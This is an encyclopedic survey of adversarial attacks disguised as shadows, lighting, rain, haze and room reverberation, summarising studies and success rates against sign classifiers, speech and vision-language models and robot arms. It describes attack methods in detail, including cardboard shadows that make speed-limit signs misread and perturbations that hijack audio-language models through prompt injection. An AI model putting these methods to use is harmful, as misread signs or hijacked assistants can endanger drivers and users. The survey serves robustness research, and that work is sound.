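# Adversarial attacks disguised as shadows, weather, reverberation and other environmental effects

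## What is an attack disguised as an environmental effect?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model tries to make the model err by deliberately altering its input. The altered input, called an adversarial example, usually looks or sounds normal to a person, who would still give the right answer. In the best-known kind of attack, the attacker computes a faint noise and adds it to a photograph or recording. Some newer attacks use distortions that also occur naturally, such as a shadow across a road sign, rain on a lens or the echo of a room. The attacker adjusts the position, strength or shape of the effect until the model fails. Researchers have built such attacks against image classifiers, road-sign recognisers and speech recognisers, and since 2025 against large models that combine language with images or sound. These attacks pose a security problem because a person who notices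 the distortion can attribute it to an innocent cause, and because a system that works outdoors has to accept similar distortions every day.

### Small changes and ordinary ones

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, give the classic form of an adversarial example:

x′ = x + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, d is the perturbation and ε is a fixed limit on its size. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the whole perturbation as a single number, such as the largest change to any pixel value or the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the limit that changes the model's output the most. The survey illustrates this norm-bounded perturbation with a photograph of a robin, which a standard classifier labelled correctly with 98.23% confidence.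 An attack that changed no pixel value by more than 4/255 (four steps on a scale of 255) made the classifier mislabel the photograph, and people cannot see the difference.

An environmental perturbation has another form:

x′ = T(x; p)

T is a function that imitates a natural effect, and p is a short list of numbers that the attacker may choose. The limits apply to p, not directly to the distance between x′ and x, so a shadow can move but must remain a shadow. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) models a shadow on a road sign as a darker triangle, so p holds the six coordinates of its corners, and a further number sets the darkness. The rain model in *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has six numbers for the brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur of the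 drops, and a few more for the light. By comparison, a norm-bounded attacker can slightly change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image separately.

So the environmental attacker has far fewer choices, which limits what the attack can achieve. Zhong and colleagues found it difficult to make a sign classifier choose a particular wrong label with shadows alone, and settled for making it consistently wrong.

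In return, each choice can change the input a great deal. In a sample of 400 photographs with real shadows, the same team found that lightness inside the shadow averaged 43% of the lightness outside it, while the two colour channels kept 99% and 90% of their values. At that ratio, a pixel at 200 on a lightness scale of 0 to 255 would drop to 86, a change of 114 steps, compared with four in the attack on the robin. Yet a shadow on a sign doesn't startle anyone. A norm measures only how far each value moved, while a human observer goes roughly by whether the change has an everyday cause.

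The same gap appears in sound. Speech in a room reaches a microphone directly and as many delayed, weaker copies reflected from the walls, which together make up the reverberation. Engineers describe a room by its impulse response, the sound a microphone would record there after a single ideal click. They reproduce the room's echo by convolution, which uses the impulse response to add up delayed copies of the speech. Instead of adding noise to the speech (x + d), *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) convolves it with a slightly altered impulse response r′ (x ∗ r′). Measured against the original dry speech, the result had a signal-to-noise ratio below −4 decibels, meaning that the difference carried more than two and a half times the power of the speech. Measured against the same speech with an ordinary echo, the ratio was 18.7 to 30.3 decibels, and the difference carried only between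 about a seventieth and a thousandth of the power, so nearly all of the change was ordinary echo. *ClearMask* (2025), a paper on protecting voices from imitation, reports a finding from hearing research that people cannot make out reverberation that dies away quickly.

An attack meant to pass as an environmental effect may not look ordinary, and authors tend to be generous in judging this. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, relit photographs with a few simulated lamps and had the model GPT-4o grade their naturalness on a four-point scale. Unaltered photographs averaged 3.65, randomly relit ones 2.56, and those with lighting tuned against one common model 2.11, so most of the loss came from the relighting itself. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023) criticizes earlier rain and haze attacks more bluntly, saying they often look unnatural because the simulation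 is crude or because attack strength took priority.

### Three cases that papers often mix

The phrase "adversarial weather" can mean three quite different things.

One is a natural failure, such as when a model that steers well in clear air steers badly in fog. No attacker is involved, so nobody chose p.

Another case is the worst natural condition that a search can find. Somebody, very often a tester with no ill intent, tries possible fogs or lightings on a computer and keeps the most harmful. This doesn't require an attacker either, and the condition found may be rare or may never occur. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much accuracy can differ between random conditions and the worst one found. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model that matches images with text, labelled 97% of their 300 test photographs correctly, but only 71% under random lighting and 46% under the most harmful lighting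 that the search found. A larger model, EVA-CLIP, went from 98% to 93% and then to 84%. Accuracy under random lighting is a rough measure of average-case robustness, because the researchers set the range of lightings and nobody knows how often each occurs outside. Accuracy under the most harmful lighting found is an optimistic estimate of worst-case robustness, since a better search might find something worse.

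Only a staged effect needs an attacker in the full sense, meaning a person who puts up a board to cast a shadow at a computed angle or plays a doctored recording through a loudspeaker. Zhong and colleagues cast their shadows on real signs and filmed them with a moving camera. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes a triangular patch of light with nine adjustable parameters, designed to be cast onto a real scene.

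Much of the weather literature belongs to the middle case but uses the vocabulary of the last. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) labels one experiment a real-world attack but concedes that nobody can control natural rain. It shows that a simulation can reproduce rain that defeats the model. The important exception is when the attacker supplies the image or sound file and can add the rain with software. An example found by search then becomes an attack as soon as someone uploads it. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues assume this kind of access, in which a third party tampers with a recording that a user later gives to a voice assistant but has no control over what the user asks.

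### What the attacker knows, wants and can reach

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's knowledge, aims and access, and results make little sense without one. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Some black-box systems return confidence scores, which tell the attacker whether a change helped a little. Others return only the final label, which makes the attack harder. The shadow attack by Zhong and colleagues needs only confidence scores, while the main reverberation experiments in *AdvReverb* were white-box. NIST also counts adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defences, as part of the white-box setting.

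An attack is targeted if it aims for a specific wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives the targeted example of a face recogniser that mistakes an official for one specific criminal. A person who wears patterned clothes to escape a surveillance camera is making an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks are harder, and the success rate for one type is a poor guide to the success rate for the other.

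Attacks also differ in where the attacker intervenes. For vision, *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which edit pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which alter the object, the light or the lens beforehand. Distance, viewing angle and illumination then distort whatever the physical attacker designed. The four-step changes that fooled the robin classifier would probably be lost in this distortion, so physical attacks have to be strong enough for a camera to pick up, which usually makes them visible to people too. Environmental effects avoid this problem because they are already strong and visible. Shadows and lights also let the attacker avoid touching the sign.

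### How the search works

An attacker with white-box access normally uses gradients, which show how each small change to the input would shift the output, and adjusts the input accordingly. This works for convolution, and Chen and colleagues used it for reverberation in *AdvReverb*. It works badly for many other effects. A pixel is either inside a shadow's triangle or outside it, with no gradual change in between, and when Zhong and colleagues tried to estimate gradients, the values exploded or vanished. The relighting software that Liu and colleagues used also blocks gradients.

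Gradient-free search tries different settings and compares the results, which is feasible when p contains a handful of numbers. The shadow attack uses particle swarm optimisation, which starts with a group of candidate settings, called a swarm. In each round, the program renders the effect for each candidate, measures the model's confidence in the correct answer, and moves the candidate towards a mix of the best settings it has found so far and the best settings found by the whole swarm. The search stops when the model makes an error, or restarts from new random settings if it runs out of rounds.

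The lighting and rain attacks on vision-language models, which process images and text together, use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over p instead of a swarm. The program draws a batch of settings from the distribution, renders and scores each one, and ranks them. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the most harmful settings and stretches it in their direction, so that the next batch is more likely to contain harmful settings. Over many batches, the distribution narrows around a harmful condition.

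A setting that works on one still photograph may fail from two metres further back. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which builds the disturbances into the search. Instead of the model's confidence on a single image, the attacker minimises an average:

minimise over p: E_t [ f_y( t( T(x; p) ) ) ]

Here f_y is the model's confidence in the correct answer y, t is a random transformation, and E_t is the average over many such transformations. Zhong and colleagues used random changes in resolution, brightness, perspective and motion blur. They also varied the shadow's darkness, in case the real shadow came out lighter or darker than planned. A shadow that scores well on this average has a fair chance of working as a car approaches the sign, but it may still fail because the real scene may contain disturbances that the transformations didn't include.

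### How researchers count success

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wants, which may be a specific output or any wrong one. If an attacker alters four recordings to cause any error and a speech system gets three of them wrong, the rate is 75%.

Now suppose that an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual each input is, gives the four attacked recordings 4, 5, 7 and 8, and four clean ones 1, 2, 3 and 6. The AUC is the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. The attacked recording scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the operator flags every score of 5 or more, the detector wrongly flags one of the four clean recordings and misses one of the four attacked ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold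 where these two rates match, which here is 0.25. Guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better for the defender. If the missed recording is also one of the three that fooled the speech system, one of the four attacks succeeds against both the detector and the speech system.

The same measure applies to human listeners. In *AdvReverb*, 30 volunteers rated how likely each clip was to be an attack. Their equal error rate was 0.06 to 0.07 for two common kinds of added noise and 0.33 for the tuned reverberation, so they had trouble detecting the reverberation but still did better than chance. Noise hidden below the threshold of hearing was nearly as hard to detect, at 0.28.

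An attack's reported success rate can include errors that the attack did not cause. Liu and colleagues report a 54% success rate against OpenCLIP. That figure counts all of the model's errors after relighting, although the model already misread 3% of the original photographs.

### From obstacle to attack

Adversarial examples against spam filters date back to 2004, and those against deep neural networks to 2013. From 2016 on, researchers made physical versions using printed images, spectacle frames and stickers, and the environment was at first an obstacle. Audio attacks that had worked as files failed when played aloud because of echo. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) dealt with this by optimising the added noise over impulse responses recorded in many places. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019)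 used simulated rooms for the same purpose, but the noise that still worked in them was easier to hear.

Weather was first used as a test condition. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, generated fog with a neural network to test steering models, and proposed defining perturbations by how similar two images look to people instead of by added noise. In the same year, the adversarial rain paper began tuning rain to fool the model, and haze attacks appeared at around that time. Shadow attacks followed in 2022. Raindrop attacks appeared in 2023, including *AdvRain* (2023), which targets camera-based systems. At the end of that year, *AdvReverb* used echo, which had hindered earlier audio attacks, as the means of attack.

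Since 2025 these attacks have targeted larger models. After the lighting attack by Liu and colleagues, *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to suggest lighting that suited each scene, then tuned that lighting against vision-language models. An attack disguised as rain followed against the same class of models in January 2026. In April 2026 Chen, Wang and colleagues shaped the perturbations in their prompt-injection study to resemble natural reverberation. They hijacked all 13 of the audio-language models (language models that take sound directly as input) they tested, with average success rates of 79% to 96%.

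## How can shadows and lighting make a vision model misread a scene?

A classifier can misread a road sign because part of it is too dark or too bright. Zhong and colleagues studied the dark case in 2022, and several later lighting attacks either copy part of their design or are compared with it.

### A triangle of shade

The shadow attack works in LAB colour space, which describes each pixel by its lightness (L) and two colour values, one for the balance between green and red (A) and one for the balance between blue and yellow (B). Inside the triangle, the program multiplies the lightness by a coefficient k and leaves the colours alone:

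L′ = k · L, A′ = A, B′ = B

The standard setting was k = 0.43, the average in the team's sample of real shadows. This lowers a pixel's lightness from 80 out of 100 to 34.4, while a paler shadow with k = 0.70 lowers it only to 56. The shadow changes pixels only where the triangle overlaps the sign. Real shadows have softer edges and shift the colour slightly, but this crude version takes almost no time to render, which matters because the search for the triangle's three corners needs many renderings.

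The team tested the attack on two public collections of sign photographs, LISA (16 types of US sign) and GTSRB (43 types of German sign). For each collection, they targeted a small neural network with a 2018 design that classified at least 99% of the unaltered signs correctly. In the results below, a query is one image submitted to the classifier, and average query counts include only successful attacks.

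| Shadow coefficient k | Success, LISA | Success, GTSRB | Queries, LISA | Queries, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (very dark) | 100.00% | 97.37% | 27 | 98 |
| 0.43 (average real shadow) | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91 | 127 |
| 0.55 | 93.18% | 84.25% | 169 | 188 |
| 0.70 (pale) | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293 | 343 |

Paler shadows fool the model less often, and those that work take more tries to find. At k = 0.20, the attacker needed only 27 tries on average against the US signs, so many very dark triangles would probably work wherever they fell. At k = 0.70, the exact position matters much more. An attacker outdoors can't simply choose a low k, because it depends on the sun, the surroundings and the camera. Zhong and colleagues therefore cast a trial shadow on the real sign first and measured k from that.

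They also left out photographs in which the sign was already dark or in shadow, so the success rates apply to well-lit signs. Shadows with more corners succeeded more often. On the German signs, a nine-sided shadow succeeded 97.59% of the time, against 90.80% for a triangle in the same comparison. The team kept the triangle because a nine-sided shadow looks contrived and is harder to cast.

A moving car captures a sign in many frames and can classify it by majority vote, so an attack that causes a different error in each frame might fail. The researchers therefore searched twice. They first found a shadow that produced any wrong label, then adjusted it to raise the classifier's confidence in that label.

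For the outdoor test, the researchers used a piece of cardboard to shade a US "speed limit 25" sign and filmed 220 frames while moving towards it. The classifier misread every frame, and it read 211 of them (95.91%) as "speed limit 35", so a majority vote across frames would not have corrected the error. The researchers repeated the test in a dark stairwell with a flashlight and four speed-limit signs, taking 100 frames of each. The classifier misread 95% to 100% of the frames, and the most common wrong label accounted for 71% to 93%, depending on the sign.

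These videos are good evidence that a shadow designed on a computer can still fool a classifier when cast with real cardboard, but weaker evidence that it would fool a car. For the outdoor video, the researchers drew a box around the sign by hand in each frame and gave the classifier only the contents, whereas a vehicle has to find the sign itself. The outdoor result also comes from a single sign. The method needs one strong light source, because the shadow becomes too pale under weak light or among several lamps. Retraining the classifiers on random shadows made the attack harder, but most attempts still succeeded.

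Because the sun moves, a fixed board casts its harmful shadow only at certain times. Zhong and colleagues used this to time attacks in a simulation with eight German signs. They designed shadows that would reach the harmful position at 8:30 a.m. and be harmless for most of the day. The effect lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one case, the classifier classified a "speed limit 30" sign as 80 for about two minutes, then as 20 for another 45 seconds, and then correctly again. The team did not try this with a real board and real sun.

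In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) used a search to tune one shadow over a sequence of images of the same sign as a car approaches it, instead of randomly distorting a single photograph. The shadow's shape and darkness stay fixed, while its size changes with the distance to the sign. The search rewards shadows for causing wrong labels and for disrupting the classifier's visual attention.

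### Patches of bright light

A patch of light is not simply a shadow in reverse. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (2024), showed that changing the lightness alone gives a poor imitation, because bright light also changes the saturation of red paint and produces reflections on black lettering. They trained a neural network G to predict the change instead:

x′ = x + G(x, M)

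The mask M marks the lit area, here a circle described by its centre and radius. For the digital tests, the researchers trained G on sign photographs they had brightened by hand. For real signs, they refined it on a 20-second video of each sign under a moving light.

Grad-based search had failed for the shadow triangles, but Hsiao and colleagues plotted the classifier's error for every position of a circle on one sign and found slopes that a search could follow. Their program tries a small move in each direction and takes the one that increases the error most. Where the error doesn't change, it restarts from another position.

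They attacked two classifiers per collection and separated daytime photographs from night-time ones. With 120 queries, the daytime success rates were 65.1% and 60.9% on German signs and 82.2% and 73.0% on US signs. At night they were 94.2% and 93.4% on German signs and 87.3% and 98.8% on US signs. According to the abstract, success exceeded 70% on all the digital datasets, but for both German-sign classifiers the daytime rate exceeded 70% only at 400 queries, the largest number tried.

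The researchers suggest that the German collection has too few night photographs to train a classifier for night scenes, while the US collection has plenty. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why one of the US classifiers also became much easier to fool at night, with the attack's success rate rising from 73.0% to 98.8%.

Another of their comparisons shows that a low success rate can mean either that the model is robust or just that the attacker stopped early. Every circle is also an ellipse, so an attacker who can use ellipses could do at least as well as one restricted to circles. Yet on 100 US signs, circles succeeded 63.2% of the time and ellipses only 50.5%. Both searches used the same 120 queries, which evidently weren't enough to find the best ellipses.

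In the physical test, the team shone light on four working traffic signs around their campus, reflecting sunlight with a mirror by day and using a flashlight at night. The classifier misread all four signs under both conditions. It took a "general caution" sign for "right-of-way at the next intersection", with 62% confidence by day and 99% at night. Four signs are enough to show that the effect is real, but too few to show how often it would occur.

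Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RFLA*, had already used reflected sunlight as an attack, casting coloured light in a chosen shape. Projector and laser attacks work in the dark but weaken in strong daylight, so they used the sun as the light source. The program places a circle on the image, draws a polygon with its corners on that circle, and uses particle swarm optimisation to tune the position, shape, colour and opacity.

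On 1,000 photographs of everyday subjects, triangles of coloured light fooled six standard image classifiers 98.0% of the time on average, and hexagons 99.5%. Some of this success probably came from covering up the object, since a circle's radius could reach half the picture's height and the colour could be up to 70% opaque. A thin line, which covers very little, succeeded only about 78% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that success rose with opacity. On 200 stop signs, where a mask kept the light within the sign, triangles fooled the US classifier 68.5% of the time and hexagons 97.5%. Every shape fooled the German classifier every time.

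Hexagons of light tuned against one of the six classifiers also fooled the other five between 44% and 64% of the time. For the physical test, Wang and colleagues lit six printed photographs in eight colours, using either sunlight reflected from a mirror or a flashlight, and photographed them from two metres. Each of the three classifiers tested misread 39 of the 48 sunlit pictures and 42 of the 48 lit by flashlight. These results come from only six images, and the team concedes that the attack works poorly in fog and rain.

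*Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a workshop study, compared the effects of digitally added shadows, patches of light and obstructions on the same sign classifiers. Networks with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to crop, rotate and rescale the input before the rest of the network processes it, held up best, particularly against changes in lighting. This suggests that part of the weakness lies in the design of the small sign classifiers that most studies in this area attack.

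### Relighting a whole photograph

Attacks on vision-language models have to deal with scenes of every kind, and a mask around a road sign is no use there. The Illumination Transformation Attack, by Liu and colleagues, changes the light across the whole picture. It describes the light by a few imaginary lamps and adds up their contributions at each point z:

F(z) = Σᵢ Iᵢ · exp( −‖z − cᵢ‖² / 2rᵢ² )

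Each lamp i has a position cᵢ (two numbers), an intensity Iᵢ and a radius rᵢ. Its light is strongest at the centre and falls to about 61% of that strength at distance rᵢ. With three lamps, the attacker chooses 12 numbers. IC-Light, an image-generating model built for relighting, then redraws the photograph under that light.

The search tries 20 lightings per round for up to 200 rounds, so it can test up to 4,000 versions of a single photograph, compared with about 100 queries for the shadow attack. It penalises lightings that change the picture's appearance too much and lamps placed too close together.

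The targets were four versions of CLIP, a family of models that includes OpenCLIP and EVA-CLIP. In April 2026, *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* used the same 300 photographs and models to test a rival method, MSLA, which overlays one small triangle of coloured light. A genetic algorithm tunes the triangle by combining the settings of the most harmful candidates and randomly changing some of those settings. Both studies also give results for the older sign attacks, adapted to these photographs. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each model still labelled correctly.

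| Lighting | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Tuned patch of natural light | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Tuned shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Random relighting | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| Tuned relighting | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Tuned coloured triangle (MSLA) | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

Random relighting, with no search, harmed all four models more than a carefully tuned shadow did. This may be because relighting changes the whole scene, or because IC-Light redraws the photograph and small errors in the redrawing confuse CLIP regardless of the light. Liu and colleagues mention overexposure and underexposure as side effects they had to restrain. The drop in performance from random to tuned relighting is therefore a better measure of what the attacker's search adds.

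The triangle was by far the most damaging attack, although it could cover at most about 5% of a square picture. It replaced half of the colour underneath, and its success rate was low when it replaced less than 30%. In this comparison, a strong change in one place did more damage than a gentle change across the whole picture.

Many larger models that write captions and answer questions use a version of CLIP to process the image. Both teams therefore tuned the lighting to fool CLIP, then showed the same pictures to the larger models. An attacker using this method needs no access to the larger model, only a good guess about which image encoder it contains. As judged by GPT-4, LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of the questions correctly with unaltered photographs, 50% with random relighting, 43% with tuned relighting and 26% with the coloured triangle. OpenFlamingo's accuracy under the same conditions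 was 45%, 40%, 19% and 3%. Captions suffered less, with GPT-4's consistency score for LLaVA-1.6 falling from 72.1% to 61.6% under tuned relighting and 56.3% under the triangle.

Another relighting attack, by Yang and colleagues, also uses IC-Light but follows gradients through it, which requires white-box access to the target. On questions about 1,000 photographs, it reduced the accuracy of BLIP, an older vision-language model, from 86.5% to 58.3%, and that of its successor BLIP-2 from 56.8% to 40.3%. The attack first tunes the colours of the light, and then individual pixels of the image that tells IC-Light where the light falls. Yang and colleagues measured the harm to BLIP-2's captions with CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches those that people wrote. Tuning only the colours lowered the score from 1.33 to 1.14, tuning only the pixels lowered it to 0.87, and doing both lowered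 it to 0.81. Most of the damage therefore came from the second step, which goes back to changing pixels one by one instead of adjusting a short list of lighting settings. Starting from random colours instead of ChatGPT's suggestions for the initial lighting gave 0.83, so the suggestions added little to the attack's strength.

MSLA is the only one of these attacks on vision-language models that its designers also tested with real light. They used a flashlight to project the triangle onto household objects and filmed them for five to seven seconds. With the light on, one model described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. The team selected frames in which the models failed, so these examples don't show how common such errors are.

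The ranking of the CLIP models also changed. OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest to fool in digital tests, where its accuracy fell to 11%, but it was among the harder ones to fool with a real flashlight. EVA-CLIP, the most resistant in digital tests, was among the easier ones. An operator evidently can't use a digital test to predict which of two models will better resist a real lamp.

### Robots and the newest models

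Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, OpenVLA, under a single simulated lamp. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the robot failed 23.5% of the time in normal light, 38% with random lamp settings and 63% with settings tuned by a search.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found far worse results for another model, SmolVLA, with a coloured spotlight over the simulated workspace. They searched over the lamp's colour, brightness, height and beam width, and scored each setting by how far it pushed the arm off its usual path and whether the task failed. The light found by the search stayed the same for every attempt.

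| Task set | Success, normal light | Success, random spotlights | Success, searched spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from 500 attempts. Under the light found by search, the arm strayed up to 115.5 centimetres from its normal path, which could endanger anyone nearby. But random spotlights had already caused most of the failures. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model generalises poorly and that an attacker needs no special skill to exploit this weakness. SmolVLA had trained without any artificial variation in colour or brightness. When the researchers retrained it with this variation, the light found by search no longer had an effect in simulation, but on a real arm the retrained model had trouble telling colours apart.

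The two studies' results for random lighting are far apart partly because the researchers allowed different ranges of lights. Watanabe and colleagues allowed lamps of any colour, which few workplaces have.

Nobody appears to have published a lighting attack on a 2026 frontier model. The question-answering models in the relighting and triangle studies have 3 to 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and early 2024. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for attacking models that interpret physical scenes, covers the commercial models Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini, but the attacks it describes change pixels, add patches, generate new images or insert misleading text.

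The older results don't allow a confident guess about newer models, which would have to be tested. Under relighting, the largest CLIP model lost the least accuracy, and the relighting and MSLA papers both suggest that size may help. With the coloured triangle, however, correct answers fell by 38 to 57 percentage points across all six question-answering models, and the largest two were not consistently better than the rest. Newer models were also trained on far more pictures, presumably including many in odd lighting, and their image encoders may differ from the ones these attacks target.

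### Is a projected beam natural?

Researchers disagree about which of these attacks are natural, and each team tends to define the term so that its own method qualifies. Zhong and colleagues call laser beams and projected patterns "artificial but not natural" and offer shadows as the alternative. Hsiao and colleagues also exclude lasers and projectors, but count flashlights and mirrors as natural light because headlights or a sunlit building could produce a similar patch without an attacker. *Challenging Vision-Language Models* describes even its coloured triangle as natural in appearance. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) classes shadows and flashlights as artificial too, arguing that anyone who discovers them can tell that a person was responsible. It proposes sticking a leaf to the sign instead, since a leaf might have blown there from a nearby tree.

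This dispute confuses whether the pattern on the object could have arisen by chance with whether an investigator would find something incriminating nearby. A shadow could plausibly have arisen by chance, but it becomes suspicious if somebody notices a piece of cardboard propped up beside the road. A flashlight leaves nothing behind once its owner walks away, though the beam can be traced to that person while it is on. Patterns from lasers and projectors are hard to explain as chance, because few innocent things cast a thin bright line or a detailed picture onto a stop sign.

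How natural these effects look is a matter of degree. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that their circles work well partly because perfect circles are rare in the classifiers' training photographs, which weakens the case for calling the attack natural. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade photographs for naturalness, those with shadows tuned against OpenCLIP got the same low score as those with tuned relighting. The photographs showed everyday scenes, and the same shadow might look more natural on a road sign.

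A white patch of light from a window across the street is a fair example of an environmental perturbation. A half-opaque coloured triangle is a borderline case at best, because it needs a coloured light source and a matching stencil. The triangle produces the highest success rates against vision-language models, so those rates are better evidence of how badly these models can fail under strong local light than of how well attacks work when a passer-by would take them for ordinary lighting.

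## How can rain, fog and clouds be turned into attacks on vision models?

Attackers can't control the fog over a street the way they can control a shadow or a lamp, so most weather attacks digitally alter an image that has already been taken. Haze is the easiest effect to start with because a short equation describes it well.

### What haze does to a picture

The standard haze equation gives the brightness that a camera records for each pixel:

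I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−b · d)

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and I is its brightness in the hazy picture. A is the brightness of the haze, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera. The transmission t is the share of the light from the object that reaches the camera. It falls as d, the distance to the object, or b, a measure of how strongly the air scatters light, increases.

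Suppose a dark pixel has J = 0.2 and a bright pixel at the same distance has J = 0.8, with A = 0.9 and t = 0.6. Haze changes the dark pixel to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.48 and the bright one to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.84. Both get brighter, but the difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.36. Haze always multiplies this contrast by t, whatever the value of A. At twice the distance, t is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the contrast falls to 0.216, so distant objects fade first.

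An attacker who adds haze with software can tune b (thickness) and A (brightness or tint), and can make the haze patchy by varying b across the picture. The scene determines the distance d, so software that ignores it can produce fog that no real street would have. The equation also moves every pixel towards A, so fog brighter than everything in the scene cannot darken any pixel.

For falling rain, the attacker can tune the number, length, direction and brightness of the streaks. Drops on the lens or a window are so close to the camera that they appear as blurred blobs, and their positions matter most.

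### Early attacks and the quarrel over realism

In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020), researchers made artificial rain by scattering bright dots over an empty image, shifting them in small steps and adding up the copies. This blurs the dots into streaks, as happens to a raindrop that falls while a camera's shutter is open. The researchers added the streaks to photographs and used gradients to find the most harmful amount, direction and brightness. They also used the rain to train programs that remove rain from pictures.

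Their most useful experiment compared tuned rain with ordinary synthetic rain that covered the same area. At the heavier of two settings, ordinary rain fooled the Inception v3 classifier 45.5% of the time, while tuned rain fooled it 98.6% of the time. The same tuned pictures fooled three other classifiers 50.1% to 62.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% to 44.0% for ordinary rain. Tuning therefore helped a lot against the model the attacker had studied, but ordinary rain would have caused most of the errors in the other three.

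In *fakeWeather*, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) imitated rain, snow and hail with fixed masks of near-white pixels, based on photographs taken through wet and snowy lenses. The attack requires no search, and the attacker needs to know only the size of the image. Three networks misread between 30% and 82.5% of 200 test photographs, depending on the mask and the network. But the test photographs were only 32 pixels square, so a single-pixel snowflake spanned 3% of the width. The success rates also include errors the networks would have made without the masks. The network with the lowest rate, 30% for snow, misread about 20% of clean photographs.

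*Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023) argued that synthetic rain and haze often looked unnatural, and aimed to make more realistic drops by learning from real ones. It used 1,119 pairs of photographs, each showing a scene with and without raindrops, to train a generative adversarial network. In this method, a generator network adds raindrops to clean photographs while a second network is trained to distinguish the results from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The training also included a classifier, which rewarded the generator for drops that caused errors. To attack a particular photograph, the method then searched over the 64 numbers that control the generator's output.

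To measure realism, the team used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of pictures by the features a neural network extracts from them. They split the real raindrop photographs into two halves and measured a distance of 33.28 between them. When they replaced one half with generated versions of the same scenes, the distance was 34.03, only 2% more. When they trained the generator to put more weight on fooling the classifier, the excess grew to as much as 18%, so stronger attacks were again less realistic. The 2% figure is limited evidence of realism because the two halves show different scenes. That difference probably accounts for most of the distance in both cases, and small flaws in the drops would barely change the distance.

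The 2020 team asked 30 people to rate 60 rainy pictures on a five-point scale. Its tuned rain scored about as well as rain from a physics-based renderer and better than rain from four collections commonly used to train rain-removal programs. But all 60 pictures were synthetic, so the survey shows only that the tuned rain compared well with other artificial rain, not that people would mistake it for real rain. The researchers conceded that rain from the physics-based renderer, which accounts for the light in the scene, looked somewhat more realistic than their own.

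Both teams also used real water. The rain team fooled an object detector by pouring water from a watering can and blowing it in roughly the computed direction with an electric fan. They could not reproduce the computed brightness of the streaks, and the real rain did not look much like the simulated version.

The raindrop team sprayed water at random on a sheet of glass, then moved the glass around between a camera and a computer screen for five seconds per picture. They counted a success if at least one frame of the video fooled the classifier. By that standard, the drops fooled it on 92% of everyday photographs, 54% of Chinese road signs and 59% of German ones. A five-second video contains more than a hundred frames at ordinary frame rates, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a single frame would fail. The team also didn't compute where the drops should go, so the experiment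 shows that random drops often cause errors, but not whether an attacker could reproduce a designed pattern in water.

*AdvRain* also used raindrop patterns in 2023. The leaf attack of 2024 did not require controlling the weather, because a person can place a leaf by hand.

### Rain combined with light

The rain attack that Hu and colleagues published in January 2026 targets vision-language models and works in two stages. The first lays a fixed picture of rain, R, over the photograph x:

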